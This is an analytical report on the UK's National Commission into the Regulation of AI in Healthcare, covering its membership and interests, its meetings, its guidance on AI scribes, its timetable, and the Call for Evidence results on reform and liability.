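The government had promised "patient advocates" at the launch. On the Core Commission, speaking for patients was mainly Hughes's job. In the MHRA's April 2026 blog post *Shaping the future of healthcare*, she wrote that her role as Patient Safety Commissioner was to ensure that patients' voices "are heard and acted on". She said that as chair of the Health Systems group she had concentrated on bringing the patient's perspective into how the health service designs, introduces and oversees AI.

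However, Hughes is a doctor who holds a public office, and none of the twelve sat on the Commission as a patient or carer or came from a patient charity. The clearest patient organisation on any of the working groups was the charity coalition National Voices, one of 31 members of Health Systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in the same group, studies how AI affects the public in general. No member organisation specialised in helping injured patients bring claims, although NHS Resolution, which handles those claims for the NHS, was on the Cross-Whitehall group. If the commissioners discussed who should pay when an AI tool causes harm, they had easier access to the NHS's side of the argument than to the injured patients' side.

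The Commission mostly consulted patients through its questionnaire, focus groups and workshops rather than giving them seats. Hughes also announced a webinar for 20 May 2026 at which the public could put questions to her, Denniston and Tallon. These methods reached far more people than one or two seats could have, including people with learning disabilities, carers and young people, who rarely sit on national committees.

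But a patient who said in the January questionnaire that she wanted to know whenever a hospital used AI in her care had no say in how the commissioners later weighed her wish against the extra work for staff. A patient member could have objected to a draft before it was final. It is hard to see what the Commission would have lost by appointing a patient or two, as well as using the questionnaire, when it had places for Chua and Goldsmith.

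### How did the devolved nations take part?

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, and the Devolved Authorities group existed to bring in their perspectives. Four of the ten entries in its membership list are Welsh, three are Scottish and two are from Northern Ireland. The other is the Academy for Healthcare Science, a professional body that works across the UK. Members with direct experience of the subject included NHS Scotland's clinical safety service and a Welsh NHS group on medical device regulation.

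Both entries for Northern Ireland are government departments, so it had no hospital, university or professional body of its own in the group. Yet its legal position is the most complicated, because it follows EU device law. If the MHRA created a faster new route to market in Great Britain, a company could not use it to sell the same product in Belfast, and patients there might have to wait for a European certificate. The departments could raise this problem, but they would have had less to say about how it affected clinicians.

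Outside this group, the devolved nations had little representation. Sudlow was the only one of the twelve commissioners with a main post there. The hospital trusts on the Health Systems group were all English, and Hughes's office covers only England. Some members of the Health Systems group, such as the General Medical Council, work across the whole UK, but the commissioners knew the English health service best.

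### People and organisations with two roles

Dixon had the most visible double role, as a commissioner and as chief executive of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner. The government disclosed both roles in the launch announcement. The Health Foundation reviewed evidence and ran workshops with members of the public, so Dixon was helping to judge evidence that her own organisation had produced. The concern is not about money, because the Health Foundation is a charity and does not sell AI. But Dixon would have found it uncomfortable to point out a weakness in one of its studies, and the other commissioners might have hesitated to criticise a colleague's work. The Health Foundation reduced this risk by working with the polling company Ipsos on the workshops and by publishing the results, so outsiders can check how well the Commission's conclusions match them.

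National Voices and the Ada Lovelace Institute both sat on the Health Systems group and helped collect evidence for the Commission.

Other organisations were also represented on both tiers. HealthAI's chief executive sat on the Core Commission, and the organisation had a place on the Health Systems working group. The University of Birmingham had a place on the same group, while Denniston is a professor at the university and Ratnasuriya holds an honorary post there. None of this is improper, and health AI is a small field in the UK, but these overlaps mean that the 82 organisations represent fewer than 82 independent points of view.

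The companies on the Technology group had a more direct interest in the outcome. One of the Commission's first tasks was to advise on ambient scribes, and Heidi AI sells one. The MHRA later left plain scribes outside device law, which spares their makers the cost of complying with it. The minutes of the first three meetings don't connect Heidi AI with that decision, and the MHRA could have reached it for its own reasons.

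Newton's Tree, another member, monitors AI systems in hospitals. The Commission recommended continuous monitoring, an emphasis that the company's chief executive, Haris Shuaib, called "exactly right". He has good grounds for this opinion, because his company has seen AI's performance change once hospitals use it routinely. The company would also presumably gain customers if the government made such monitoring compulsory. Expertise and commercial interest often go together, so the Commission would have learned much less about how these products behave if it had excluded every company with something to gain.

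The MHRA's September press release included "additional supportive quotes" from nine organisations, six of which had been on a working group: the Health Research Authority, the Royal College of Radiologists, ABHI, Newton's Tree, Philips and the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. ABHI stated that it had been a member, and the Royal College of Radiologists said that it had contributed, as it also did in *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The other four did not mention their involvement in their statements. The six organisations' support shows that doctors and companies could both accept the recommendations, but it is weaker evidence of what people who had no part in drafting them thought.

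The usual way to deal with interests like these is to publish them. The MHRA's membership page gives the commissioners' posts but no register of interests, and the minutes of the first three meetings record no declarations. The commissioners may have declared their interests privately to the secretariat, and summary minutes often omit declarations. For the working groups, the MHRA published only the names of organisations, with just the main one for members who had several. A hospital doctor on the Health Systems group who also advised an AI company would therefore be listed only under the hospital's name.

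Little of the published criticism concerns the Commission's membership. The Royal College of Physicians, for example, objected to the MHRA's decision on scribes, not to the make-up of the Commission. This is mildly reassuring, but without a register of interests, critics would have had little information about the members beyond their job titles.

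## What was the Commission asked to answer, and how did it proceed?

The MHRA asked the Commission to recommend what should go into a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare, one that would be "safe, fast, and trusted", in the words of the MHRA's Call for Evidence. The MHRA itself would write the framework, so the recommendations and the framework would be published separately, on different dates.

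The task sounded narrower when Karin Smyth (2025), the Minister for Secondary Care, described it to Parliament. Two days before the first meeting, she told the House of Commons that the Commission would advise on a framework for "AI and software as medical devices". That description might have excluded a plain AI scribe or a general-purpose chatbot. Denniston, by contrast, said in a statement for the HRA that the commissioners would be "looking further ahead to the AI technologies of the future" as well as shaping a framework for 2026.

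The commissioners could only advise. They could not make or amend regulations, license an AI product, order one off the market, or bind the MHRA or anyone else. Even if every commissioner had agreed in November 2025 that scribes belonged in Class IIa, no manufacturer would have had to change anything. The MHRA would first have had to accept the advice, and if the advice conflicted with the Regulations, ministers would have had to amend them.

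### Five areas of inquiry

The Call for Evidence lists five areas on which the MHRA wanted evidence and views, and this list is the nearest thing to detailed terms of reference. The commissioners had some influence on it, because the MHRA had invited their ideas at the first meeting. The MHRA worded the areas abstractly, but each corresponds to a practical problem.

The broadest area is what the existing rules require and what should change. Suppose a company sells software for detecting cancer in mammograms and wants to retrain it every three months on images from newer machines. An Approved Body has certified one version. If every retrained version needs a new assessment, clinics may spend months using an older, less accurate one, but without that assessment, nobody independent will have checked the version in use. Better rules would have to specify which changes need a new assessment.

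The MHRA also asked about monitoring which AI products people use, and whether they use them for the intended purpose. For example, a hospital might buy software that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists read the most worrying ones first. In a short-staffed department, doctors could start treating a low-priority flag as an all-clear, although nobody has tested the software for that use. The manufacturer may never find out. Registration with the MHRA shows that a product is on sale, but not how staff use it.

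Another question is how to make sure that a product works safely both before and after sale. A developer of software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can run it on thousands of old patient records and count how many cases it would have caught. But only monitoring on real wards can show whether busy nurses will start to ignore the alarm after fifteen false ones.

Another area is the overlap between the regulation of devices, of professionals and of health services. For example, a general practice might use software to sort patients' online requests by urgency. If the software marks a man's chest pain as routine, he could wait three days. The MHRA regulates the software if it is a medical device, the General Medical Council regulates the doctors, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the practice. Each could reasonably assume that one of the others had dealt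 with the risk. The practice and the manufacturer could also end up answering much the same questions for several organisations.

The last item on the list is how to divide liability along the supply chain. For example, a hospital might draft discharge letters with a tool that runs on another company's language model. If the tool leaves out a penicillin allergy, the consultant signs the letter and the patient's GP prescribes penicillin, then the model's developer, the toolmaker, the hospital and both doctors all had some part in the harm. A doctor who expects to take all the blame has a good reason to avoid the tool, even if it makes fewer mistakes than tired doctors do. NHS Resolution published practical guidance on indemnity and liability for NHS organisations on the same day as the Commission's final report, to complement it.

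The MHRA could not settle the last two of these problems alone, because it has no authority over doctors, hospitals or the courts. A full answer to the review's questions was therefore likely to go beyond the scope Smyth described.

### What the commissioners discussed

The first meeting, on 15 October 2025, was mostly preparation. According to the MHRA's minutes, the reading included a short paper on "what good looks like", describing the regulation the UK might eventually want. The commissioners discussed rapid cycles of evaluation and sharing lessons between health systems. They agreed to find out whether planned surveys of the public and of practitioners could include questions useful to the Commission, and to draw up a plan for the Call for Evidence. Ratnasuriya later wrote on Our Health Partnership's blog that the question before them was "how we govern intelligence itself", which is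 much broader than a framework for medical devices.

On 20 November the commissioners compared the existing sources of assurance, which the MHRA lists as device regulation, clinical safety standards, NICE evaluation and professional regulation. The only substantive agreement in the minutes is that unclear liability was holding AI back. They also heard the plans for research and future meetings, and the MHRA asked them to point out any major gaps.

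By December the meetings had a routine. The four working groups discussed a subject first, and the commissioners then considered one or more papers on it, usually with the groups' comments. The minutes do not record who wrote the papers. The MHRA ran the secretariat, so its officials probably drafted most of them, which would have given the agency some control over which options the commissioners considered.

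On 15 December the commissioners discussed how to oversee AI after it has been sold. According to the MHRA, they divided the subject into four parts: better access to patient and safety data; clinicians' liability and the feedback they get; whether healthcare providers can monitor AI; and AI sold directly to the public. They considered using test beds, where a few hospitals would try out new methods of oversight. They also wanted staff and hospitals that report incidents to hear more about what happened next. This is a sensible priority, because people who never get a reply may stop reporting faults.

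At the same meeting they considered a paper on the long-term development of AI, including artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that might match human health professionals in many areas. They agreed that regulation should prepare for such systems now, so that they could be deployed quickly and safely. The minutes record no discussion of whether the health service should deploy them.

The meeting of 28 January 2026 dealt with approval before sale and produced the most important agreement in the published minutes. According to the MHRA, there was "consensus that shifting some evidential burden to post-market phases" could balance safety and innovation better, if continuous oversight also became stronger. A company might then sell its product after a smaller study and collect the rest of the evidence from patients in ordinary care. Patients would get a good product sooner, and the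 evidence would come from the conditions in which doctors use it. But the earliest patients would bear more of the risk, which is fair to them only if someone monitors the product closely. A month earlier, the commissioners had set aside part of a meeting to discuss whether providers could do this monitoring.

Two more specific ideas came up in January, a registry of devices and a "master file" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many companies build their products. In medicines regulation, a master file lets the supplier of an ingredient give confidential technical details to the regulator, and drug companies can refer to the file without seeing it. If the same system applied to AI, companies building on the same language model would not each have to document inner workings they do not know. The commissioners welcomed the papers, but the minutes do not record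 a decision on either idea.

Tallon ended the January meeting by saying that ministers would provide the support needed to implement the Commission's recommendations, which were still more than seven months away. Given that statement, it was not very surprising that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October.

On 23 February the commissioners considered "earned autonomy", in which developers with a strong record of responsible practice would face a lighter check before sale. A company that had monitored five products well, for example, might get its sixth to market faster. The MHRA records a range of views. Supporters could point to less repetition for well-run companies. The members stressed that the scheme would depend on how well a company monitored its products after sale, and they wanted a clear statement of the problem it was meant to solve. Another difficulty, which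 is not in the minutes, is that a good record with one kind of model may be little guide to a new kind, and a start-up has no record. Those at the meeting recognised, however, that small changes to the current system, "already under significant strain", were unlikely to be enough.

The commissioners turned from developers to hospitals on 20 March, at the last meeting with published minutes. One paper proposed accrediting healthcare providers with high "AI readiness", which means having the digital systems, governance and skills to use AI safely. Accredited providers would get new AI earlier. A second paper set out a route for using AI at an earlier stage of development. According to the MHRA, the commissioners agreed that "AI readiness" and "novel" AI needed to be defined first, and that early access must not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to show that their products are safe and improve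 outcomes for patients. They also suggested a fast way of resolving disputes, so that long court cases would not interrupt early access. It is unclear from the minutes whether this would cover claims by injured patients, who might not want a faster process if it gave them less chance to prove their case.

Denniston told the commissioners in February and March that these proposals were meant to stimulate discussion and were "not under active development". But the Commission took up at least one of them in September. HTN reports that it recommended a staged route to authorisation, which could include partnerships with providers that had shown enough AI readiness.

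In March an MHRA official also presented predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it intends to make to a device, how it will make and control them, and how it will assess their effects. The mammogram company, for instance, could promise to retrain only on certain kinds of image and to release a new version only if it passed a fixed accuracy test. The commissioners asked what performance data regulators would see, and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. They agreed that they needed to consider building post-market surveillance into the plans, and also wanted to consider how to monitor AI systems that will be able to produce other AI systems. Such systems would be hard to cover with a list of planned changes. Lawrence, the machine learning specialist, sent his apologies for this meeting.

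Denniston then set out the rest of the Commission's work. The commissioners would discuss professional practice and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in April, and the recommendations in May. The MHRA does not appear to have published minutes of either meeting, although its web page had promised a summary of the monthly discussions. This is the most serious gap in the public account of how the Commission worked, because the six published sets of minutes cover the stage when the commissioners were still exploring ideas. In March they had "a range of views" on several of these, and outsiders cannot see which arguments persuaded them to keep some and drop others.

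### The interim task: AI scribes

While it worked on its main recommendations, the Commission was also to advise on MHRA guidance for areas of pressing uncertainty. The MHRA gives ambient voice technology as the example on its page. At the launch, the UK government said the Commission would "immediately review" this technology.

The government had promised clarity on scribes and on tools for radiology, pathology and remote monitoring, but none of the six sets of minutes mentions any of them. In May 2026, eight months after the launch, the rules for scribes were still unsettled. Denniston briefed a committee of NHS England's board on 18 May, and NHS England's chair, Penny Dash, reported in *Board Committee updates* (2026) that the health department and NHS England were discussing joint guidance on the use of scribes and the "potential need for regulation".

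The MHRA's guidance, published on 29 July, left plain scribes outside device law, which seems to have reversed the agency's earlier position. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, previous MHRA guidance treated software as a medical device if it summarised consultations and the summaries went into patients' electronic records. The July guidance describes almost exactly that product, with the condition that a clinician reviews the summary before saving it, and the MHRA concludes that it is not a device. A scribe that saves its notes without review and orders follow-up tests by itself is a device, so the guidance did settle one case of agentic AI.

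The Commission's role in the guidance is unclear. The guidance's opening section, on its development and purpose, does not mention the Commission. In Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*, Tallon attributed the guidance to requests for clarity from NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians, and said it would "unlock faster uptake of lower risk tools". The commissioners or the working groups may have advised on it in April or May, but the published documents do not show it. The industry and the NHS got the answer that ministers had promised them, ten months after the promise of an immediate review.

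The answer may also change. The Royal College of Physicians understood the MHRA to mean that the status of plain scribes "will not change". But six weeks later the Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device, and the MHRA plans to consult in 2027 on which AI products should count as devices. That consultation seems likely to cover scribes, which are among the most widely discussed AI products in the health service.

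### From medical devices to the whole health system

By September 2026, the official description of the Commission's job had broadened. A year earlier, ministers and the MHRA had both said that the Commission would advise the MHRA. The MHRA's page for the final report says it was "established to advise government", and HSSIB also described it as a body that the MHRA had set up to advise the government. The MHRA's page also adds accountability, transparency, clinical practice, organisational governance and assurance across the whole system to the regulation of devices.

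The change was gradual. In December 2025 the MHRA asked for evidence on "AI health technologies" and accepted that a future framework should consider tools that are not medical devices. The commissioners discussed AI that people use at home without a doctor that same month. In March they spent much of a meeting on what hospitals should do, and they planned to discuss professional practice in April. In June, Medical Device Network reported that the recommendations would go to "the MHRA, health system and wider government". According to the MHRA, the final report's three main chapters cover, in order, regulation over a product's lifetime, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency.

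The description of the Commission as "established to advise government" therefore partly reflects hindsight, but it is not misleading, since the MHRA is itself part of the government. The commissioners also had good practical reasons to look beyond devices. They had agreed in January that more of the evidence should come after sale, and they needed hospitals to help collect it, but device law places few duties on hospitals.

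Advice to many organisations is harder to carry out than advice to one. Tallon had promised in 2025 that the MHRA would act on the recommendations, but that promise could cover only what the MHRA controls. In September, for example, the Commission recommended that patients should have access to redress after poor care involving AI, and asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring the relevant organisations together, according to HTN. The department had made no such promise at the launch, although it and the rest of the government have since accepted the recommendation.

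### Two timetables

The publication date for the recommendations slipped by a few months. In October 2025 the Commission was due to meet monthly until May 2026 and publish by the summer. In March 2026 Denniston expected a report in early summer. A month later, HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare offers early insights* (2026) gave the date as "over summer 2026", and by the NHS England briefing in May it had moved to September. The MHRA (2026) published the research and engagement findings on 11 June, and the recommendations followed on 10 September, just under a year after the launch. The final report includes an annex of declarations of interest, which were missing from the membership page and the early minutes.

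The framework has fallen further behind:

| Date of statement | Source | Recommendations | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | UK government, Life Sciences Sector Plan | Not mentioned | By summer 2026 |
| September 2025 | UK government, launch | No date | 2026 |
| October 2025 | MHRA, first minutes | By summer 2026 | No date |
| March 2026 | MHRA, sixth minutes | Early summer 2026 | No date |
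| May 2026 | Dash | September 2026 | No date |
| October 2026 | Government response | Published 10 September; all accepted | Draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026; consultation on definitions and risk classes in 2027 |

The Sector Plan had left almost no time between the recommendations and the framework, so a delay of a few months mattered. Even if the Commission had reported in June, the MHRA would have had only weeks to turn 44 recommendations into a framework by the end of the summer. Anything that required new regulations would have taken longer.

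The government's response of 6 October is a 42-page document that sets out what the MHRA calls "initial next steps" for each recommendation. It is not the framework either. Bone (2026), in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, quotes the government as saying that its acceptance commits the UK "to developing" a new approach to AI device regulation. One piece of practical work began on 6 October, when the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the AI Airlock, on post-market surveillance and the safe management of devices throughout their life, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

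The consultation on new definitions and risk classes will take place in 2027. Even if the MHRA issues guidance before the end of 2026, the framework that ministers promised for that year will therefore lack the rules that decide which AI products it covers and how strictly it regulates them.

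## What did the Call for Evidence ask, and who answered?

The Call for Evidence was an open questionnaire about the rules for healthcare AI, and 761 people and organisations answered it. Most wanted substantial change, but patients tended to find the existing rules too loose, while companies tended to find them too restrictive.

### The questionnaire

The MHRA opened the questionnaire on 18 December 2025 and closed it a little over six weeks later, just before midnight on 2 February 2026. Its June summary of the answers (MHRA, 2026) gives the opening date as "Thursday 19 December", but the launch press release (MHRA, 2025) gives the 18th, which was the Thursday. Most respondents used the online form, and the MHRA added the few emailed responses before the analysis. A company called SurveyOptic helped run the exercise and analyse the results, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into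 the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report*, which also covers the rest of the Commission's research.

There were eight policy questions, and respondents could skip any of them. Four offered fixed choices:

- how much the UK's framework needs to change, from "no change" to "complete overhaul";
- whether the framework is sufficient in five areas, namely safety and performance standards, data privacy and governance, transparency, clinical evidence, and post-market surveillance;
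- how the framework affects innovation, from "too restrictive" to "too loose";
- whether existing law can settle who is liable when an AI tool is involved in harm.

Respondents could write up to 500 words on each of the other four questions. The questions covered how to give the NHS fast access to safe and effective AI, how to monitor products after sale, how manufacturers, healthcare providers and professionals should share responsibility, and who should be liable when a patient comes to harm. Respondents could also submit other evidence.

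The MHRA told people in the questionnaire that they did not need technical knowledge and could, if they preferred, concentrate on the questions it had designed for "broader perspectives". These were the questions about sharing responsibility and liability for harm and about adding evidence. This affects how to read the results, because every published percentage about the rules comes from the fixed-choice questions, none of which was on this shorter list.

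Two of the fixed-choice questions also had awkward wording. The question on whether the rules were sufficient did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so a patient who had never heard of post-market surveillance had to pick the middle option, skip the question or guess. The MHRA did supply a plain-English summary of the current rules, but it covered a manufacturer's duties after sale in only four short points.

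The question on innovation combined innovation and patient safety in one scale, from "too restrictive" ("stifles innovation") to "too loose" ("risks patient safety"). Respondents who thought the rules both delayed good products and let dangerous ones through had to choose which complaint to record.

### Who replied

Individuals sent 511 of the 761 responses and organisations sent 238. The remaining 12 respondents did not say which they were. In her April 2026 blog post for the MHRA, Hughes had put the total at over 770, with a third from patients and the public. The June figure of 761 is for "unique responses", so the analysts had probably removed some duplicates by then.

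Patients, members of the public and healthcare professionals made up 59% of the individuals who responded. Of all individuals, 49% identified as female and 38% as male, while 60% were White British and 17% preferred not to give their ethnicity. The MHRA did not ask about age, health or where in the UK people lived, so the results cannot show whether people over 75, who are among the heaviest users of healthcare, had different views from people in their twenties, or whether views differed between Scotland and England.

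Industry and healthcare providers together accounted for 37% of the organisational responses. Most organisations (62%) did not develop healthcare AI, while 21% had a product in development and 16% had at least one on the market.

The MHRA's list of these organisations has 262 entries, which is more than the number of organisational responses because some individuals named their employers. BCS, the professional body for computing, appears twice, under its initials and its old name. The list also includes Microsoft, Oracle, AstraZeneca, Anxiety UK, Privacy International, a GP surgery in Lancashire and the National Office of Animal Health. OpenAI is not on this list either, although organisations could ask the MHRA not to name them.

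The Patients Association, Healthwatch England and the charity Patient Safety Learning had no seats on the working groups, but all three responded to the questionnaire. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers also responded, as did two organisations that defend doctors against claims.

### How the groups answered

The MHRA published results for all respondents together and for each of the four largest groups. "Healthcare providers" here means organisations such as hospitals and GP practices, not the professionals who work in them.

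| Group | Need for change | Transparency rules insufficient | Effect on innovation | Liability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 34% significant reform, 35% complete overhaul | 83% | 77% loose | 75% unfit for AI |
| Healthcare professionals | 54–59% significant reform | 66% | 52% loose, 37% restrictive | 50% unfit for AI, 36% has gaps |
| Healthcare providers | 54–59% significant reform | 64% | 38% loose, 48% restrictive | 49% unfit for AI, 33% has gaps |
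| Industry | 54–59% significant reform | 54% | 65% restrictive | 62% has gaps, 14% sufficient |

"Loose" and "restrictive" each combine the "somewhat" and "too" answers. On the need for change, the MHRA gives one range for the three groups other than patients and the public.

Of the five areas, respondents were most dissatisfied with the rules on safety and performance standards. Medical Device Network reported that 73% of all respondents disagreed or strongly disagreed that these rules were sufficient. The figure was 71% for transparency, 65% for post-market surveillance, and 61% each for clinical evidence and data governance.

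The groups agreed most closely on surveillance and clinical evidence. Between 61% and 68% of each group found the surveillance rules insufficient, and between 57% and 65% found the evidence requirements insufficient. Most industry respondents shared these views, even though companies would pay for much of any tightening in these areas. But the new surveillance rules had been in force for only six months when the questionnaire opened, so few respondents can have seen a full cycle of safety reports under them. Some were probably judging the older system, or relying on what they had heard about surveillance.

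The groups' views on safety differed mainly in strength. Among patients and the public, 46% strongly disagreed that the standards were sufficient, compared with 5% in industry.

Opinions were much further apart on data privacy and governance, where respondents disagreed most of all five areas. Among patients and the public, 82% thought the rules insufficient, including 57% who strongly disagreed that they were sufficient. In industry, 48% were satisfied with the rules and 37% were dissatisfied. Most of the relevant rules are in data protection law and other general statutes, which the MHRA cannot rewrite, so a new framework for medical devices could make only minor changes in this area.

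On innovation, healthcare professionals leaned towards "loose" and healthcare providers towards "restrictive". This is probably because doctors worry about trusting a tool that nobody has checked properly, while hospital managers see the paperwork they must complete before anyone can use it. But some respondents held both views. *BCS' response to the Call for Evidence* (Penketh, 2026) chose "somewhat restrictive" and also strongly disagreed that safety standards were sufficient. It argued that companies could exploit loopholes to certify risky products themselves as Class I, while small firms with pilot projects faced excessive costs and too few Approved Bodies. On this view, the rules are strict in some of the wrong places, which a single scale from restrictive to loose cannot capture.

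In every group, at least 77% of respondents thought that existing liability law either had gaps or was unfit for AI. Most of industry thought it only had gaps, which guidance and a few test cases might be enough to fill. Three-quarters of patients and the public thought it was unfit. If they are right, Parliament would probably have to pass new legislation.

### What respondents proposed

The MHRA summarised the free-text answers with words such as "some" and "many" and gave no counts, so the summary is better evidence of the range of proposals than of their popularity. It reported that respondents widely favoured regulating a product throughout its life. They wanted checks in proportion to risk before sale, and continuous measurement of how the product performs in real clinics afterwards. Many also asked for stronger clinical evidence, simpler approvals, clearer guidance on which products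 are medical devices, and better coordination between regulators.

Almost anyone could support such a list, but the submissions that organisations published themselves show how much they disagreed about the details. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2026), the professional body for GPs, wanted AI tools in general practice to be Class II or above by default, which would require an Approved Body to check nearly all of them. The trade association techUK (2026) complained that device law already covers too many low-risk tools. It proposed a fast track for these and a full assessment for riskier products.

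Both organisations called their proposals proportionate to risk, and an analyst could fairly list both under the same finding, but they would disagree about an AI scribe in a GP surgery. The MHRA's July 2026 guidance on scribes was much closer to techUK's position.

Both techUK and the RCGP warned that people were turning to AI tools outside any proper oversight, but they gave different explanations. techUK blamed slow approvals, while the RCGP blamed uncertainty, because several bodies share responsibility for AI and regional NHS organisations give GPs inconsistent guidance. If techUK is right, fewer checks would bring more of this use under oversight, whereas the RCGP's explanation suggests that clearer rules could do so even if they were stricter.

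The dispute over risk classes arises partly from the large difference in requirements between them. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists says in its *MHRA call for Evidence* (2026) that requirements rise so sharply from Class I to Class II that manufacturers have an incentive to design products to qualify for the lower class. A company might remove a useful diagnostic feature to avoid the cost of a certificate. The college wanted classes that match how clinicians use a product, quicker NHS access for low-risk tools, and a fast track for products that trusted regulators abroad had already assessed. The Faculty of Public Health suggested authorising products in steps.

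BCS made some of the most specific proposals on monitoring. Before getting approval to sell a product, a company would have to show that it could monitor it, not just that it planned to. AI that a hospital builds for itself, which the current rules exempt, would need checks in proportion to its risk. BCS also wanted to end confidentiality agreements that stop hospitals from telling one another about failures. This would cost little, and a hospital considering an AI tool could learn that another had tried it and given up.

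Many respondents wanted better reporting of incidents. The RCGP said it was aware of very few AI-related reports to the Yellow Card scheme, despite anecdotes about faults, and thought GPs might not bother to report problems that seemed minor or ambiguous. It therefore wanted automatic monitoring as well as reports from staff. One healthcare professional asked for a central system that "mirrors" the Yellow Card scheme and collects reports of hallucinations and misdiagnoses. The Yellow Card scheme already takes such reports if the software is a medical device, but the MHRA found that some professionals did not know this. Publicising the scheme might therefore achieve part of what a new system would, at less cost. It would not help with tools that medical device law does not cover, which is a good argument for the RCGP's proposal of one channel for all digital safety concerns.

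The Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees the regulators of health professionals, wanted reports to distinguish faults in a product from mistakes in using it. It also wanted staff to be able to report an error without fear of blame if they had used the tool as intended and worked within their competence and professional standards.

Two common demands, continuous monitoring and patient privacy, conflict. Monitoring a product continuously means comparing its results with what later happened to the patients, and device law gives that job to the manufacturer. But patients and the public objected strongly to companies using NHS data without clear consent, and some respondents did not want monitoring to give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential records. Hospitals could do the comparison themselves and send the company only totals. That would protect privacy but add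 work for hospitals, and the Royal College of Ophthalmologists wanted manufacturers to take the main responsibility for combining and analysing the data to spare NHS providers the work.

Some proposals got little attention in the MHRA's summary. Das-Gupta and Begley (2026) wrote *Aligning vision and reality* for an NHS-linked body in south London that helps spread new technology. They pointed out that the summary had little on cost-effectiveness, although their submission had called it a critical gap. They argued that an AI tool might read scans accurately and still be poor value for the NHS. Cost is mainly a matter for NICE, which may be why it seemed marginal in an exercise run by the device regulator. Their submission had also proposed national platforms for testing algorithms independently.

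### The two liability scenarios

The last policy question was who should be liable when a patient is harmed and an AI tool was involved. The MHRA suggested two scenarios to consider.

In one, the tool is right and the professional overrides it. For example, software marks a shadow on a chest X-ray as probable cancer, but the doctor decides it is an old scar and sends the patient home. In the other, the tool is wrong and the professional trusts it. The software marks the X-ray as clear, and a doctor who is short of time agrees without looking closely.

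The doctor makes a mistake in both scenarios, so a respondent who started from them would naturally think first about the doctor's share of the blame. Neither scenario covers an AI system that acts without a clinician or a chatbot a patient uses at home, although the commissioners were considering both.

The Royal College of Ophthalmologists answered the most directly. In the first scenario, it thought the clinician might be liable for ignoring a reliable result, but that the hospital would be liable instead if it had not provided adequate training. In the second, it thought the manufacturer and the clinician should share liability, because the device was faulty and the clinician had not used good judgement.

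The RCGP rejected the premise that an AI tool's answer is simply correct or incorrect. It argued that general practice involves probabilities and that good decisions also depend on what the patient wants. If software recommends an invasive test for a frail woman of 90 who would rather not have it, a GP who overrides it may be doing the right thing even if the woman turns out to have the disease. The college did not want doctors who could justify such decisions to be automatically liable. This is convincing for choices about treatment and referral but less so for the X-ray, since the patient either has a tumour or does not.

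BCS quietly changed the first scenario. It considered a clinician who overrides a correct AI tool for good reasons, and concluded that the manufacturer would not usually be liable. This is an easier case than the one the MHRA had described. For the second scenario, BCS divided liability according to the cause of the error:

- the manufacturer answers for foreseeable faults, such as inadequate data or a display that presents a guess as a certainty;
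- the healthcare provider answers for a lack of local testing, training or monitoring;
- the clinician answers for using the tool outside their training or its approved use, or for ignoring clear warnings.

Some respondents would hold the professional liable, some the provider and some the manufacturer, and many wanted the three to share liability. Shared liability is easy to support because it doesn't specify the size of each share. If the patient with the missed cancer wins £300,000, somebody still has to decide whether the software company pays most of it or almost none. BCS wanted the MHRA to publish guidance on who would normally be liable in typical cases. This would help hospitals write contracts and arrange insurance, but it would not bind a court.

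In a letter of 30 January 2026, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers answered only the question on existing law. It thought the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets people claim for a defective product without proving that the maker was negligent, could in principle cope with new technology. But it said a patient would find it extremely hard to sue a well-resourced manufacturer, especially a foreign software company.

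It also drew attention to a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes legal statements on new technologies. The taskforce thinks the Act currently covers products with AI built into them but not AI supplied purely as software. A patient harmed by a faulty algorithm could therefore use the Act if the algorithm was inside a scanner, but not if it was supplied as a download. That difference is hard to justify, and it supports the majority of patients who thought the law unfit for AI.

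### Did people reject an overhaul?

In April, Hughes wrote that people wanted "meaningful change, but not a complete overhaul". Digital Health's *People want reform of AI regulation in healthcare but not overhaul* repeated this before the MHRA had published any figures. In June, the MHRA's longer report included the key finding that "all stakeholder groups support significant reform, but not a complete redesign".

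That is wrong for patients and the public, of whom 35% chose a complete overhaul and 34% significant reform. A page later, the same report describes public views as "more mixed", and the MHRA's separate summary of the questionnaire also gives the two percentages correctly. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) mistakenly gives the patient and public figures as those for all respondents, of whom 50% chose significant reform and 21% an overhaul.

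A weaker claim is defensible, that significant reform was the middle position in every group. If the patients and members of the public who gave a definite answer were ranked from those who wanted no change to those who wanted everything replaced, the middle person would have chosen significant reform, because fewer than half wanted an overhaul. An overhaul was still their most common answer, though if about 250 of them replied, it led by only two or three people.

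The labels also meant different things to different respondents. The RCGP chose a complete overhaul, which the MHRA had defined as replacing the current framework entirely. Yet most of the RCGP's proposals would build on the existing system. These include clearer guidance, higher default risk classes, fixed points at which an update triggers a new review, and easier reporting. BCS chose significant reform, but its proposals look at least as radical as the RCGP's, because it called for a shift away from the "static, product-based approach" that underlies device law.

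The RCGP's answer on clinical evidence shows the same difficulty. It agreed that the requirements were sufficient, so it counts as satisfied. But it explained in the text of its response that it meant only the evidence needed to sell a device, and that it had "deep concerns" about the evidence that current AI tools deliver their claimed benefits.

Companies had their own reasons to prefer reforming the current rules to replacing them. The trade body ABHI (2026) called the UK's general approach "a sound foundation" and complained mainly of ambiguity about risk classes, evidence and the boundaries of device law. A firm that has paid for certification under the current rules would lose some of that investment if the government replaced them. Replacement has fewer obvious drawbacks for patients, although a long period without settled rules could delay products that would help them.

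### Whose opinions do the percentages describe?

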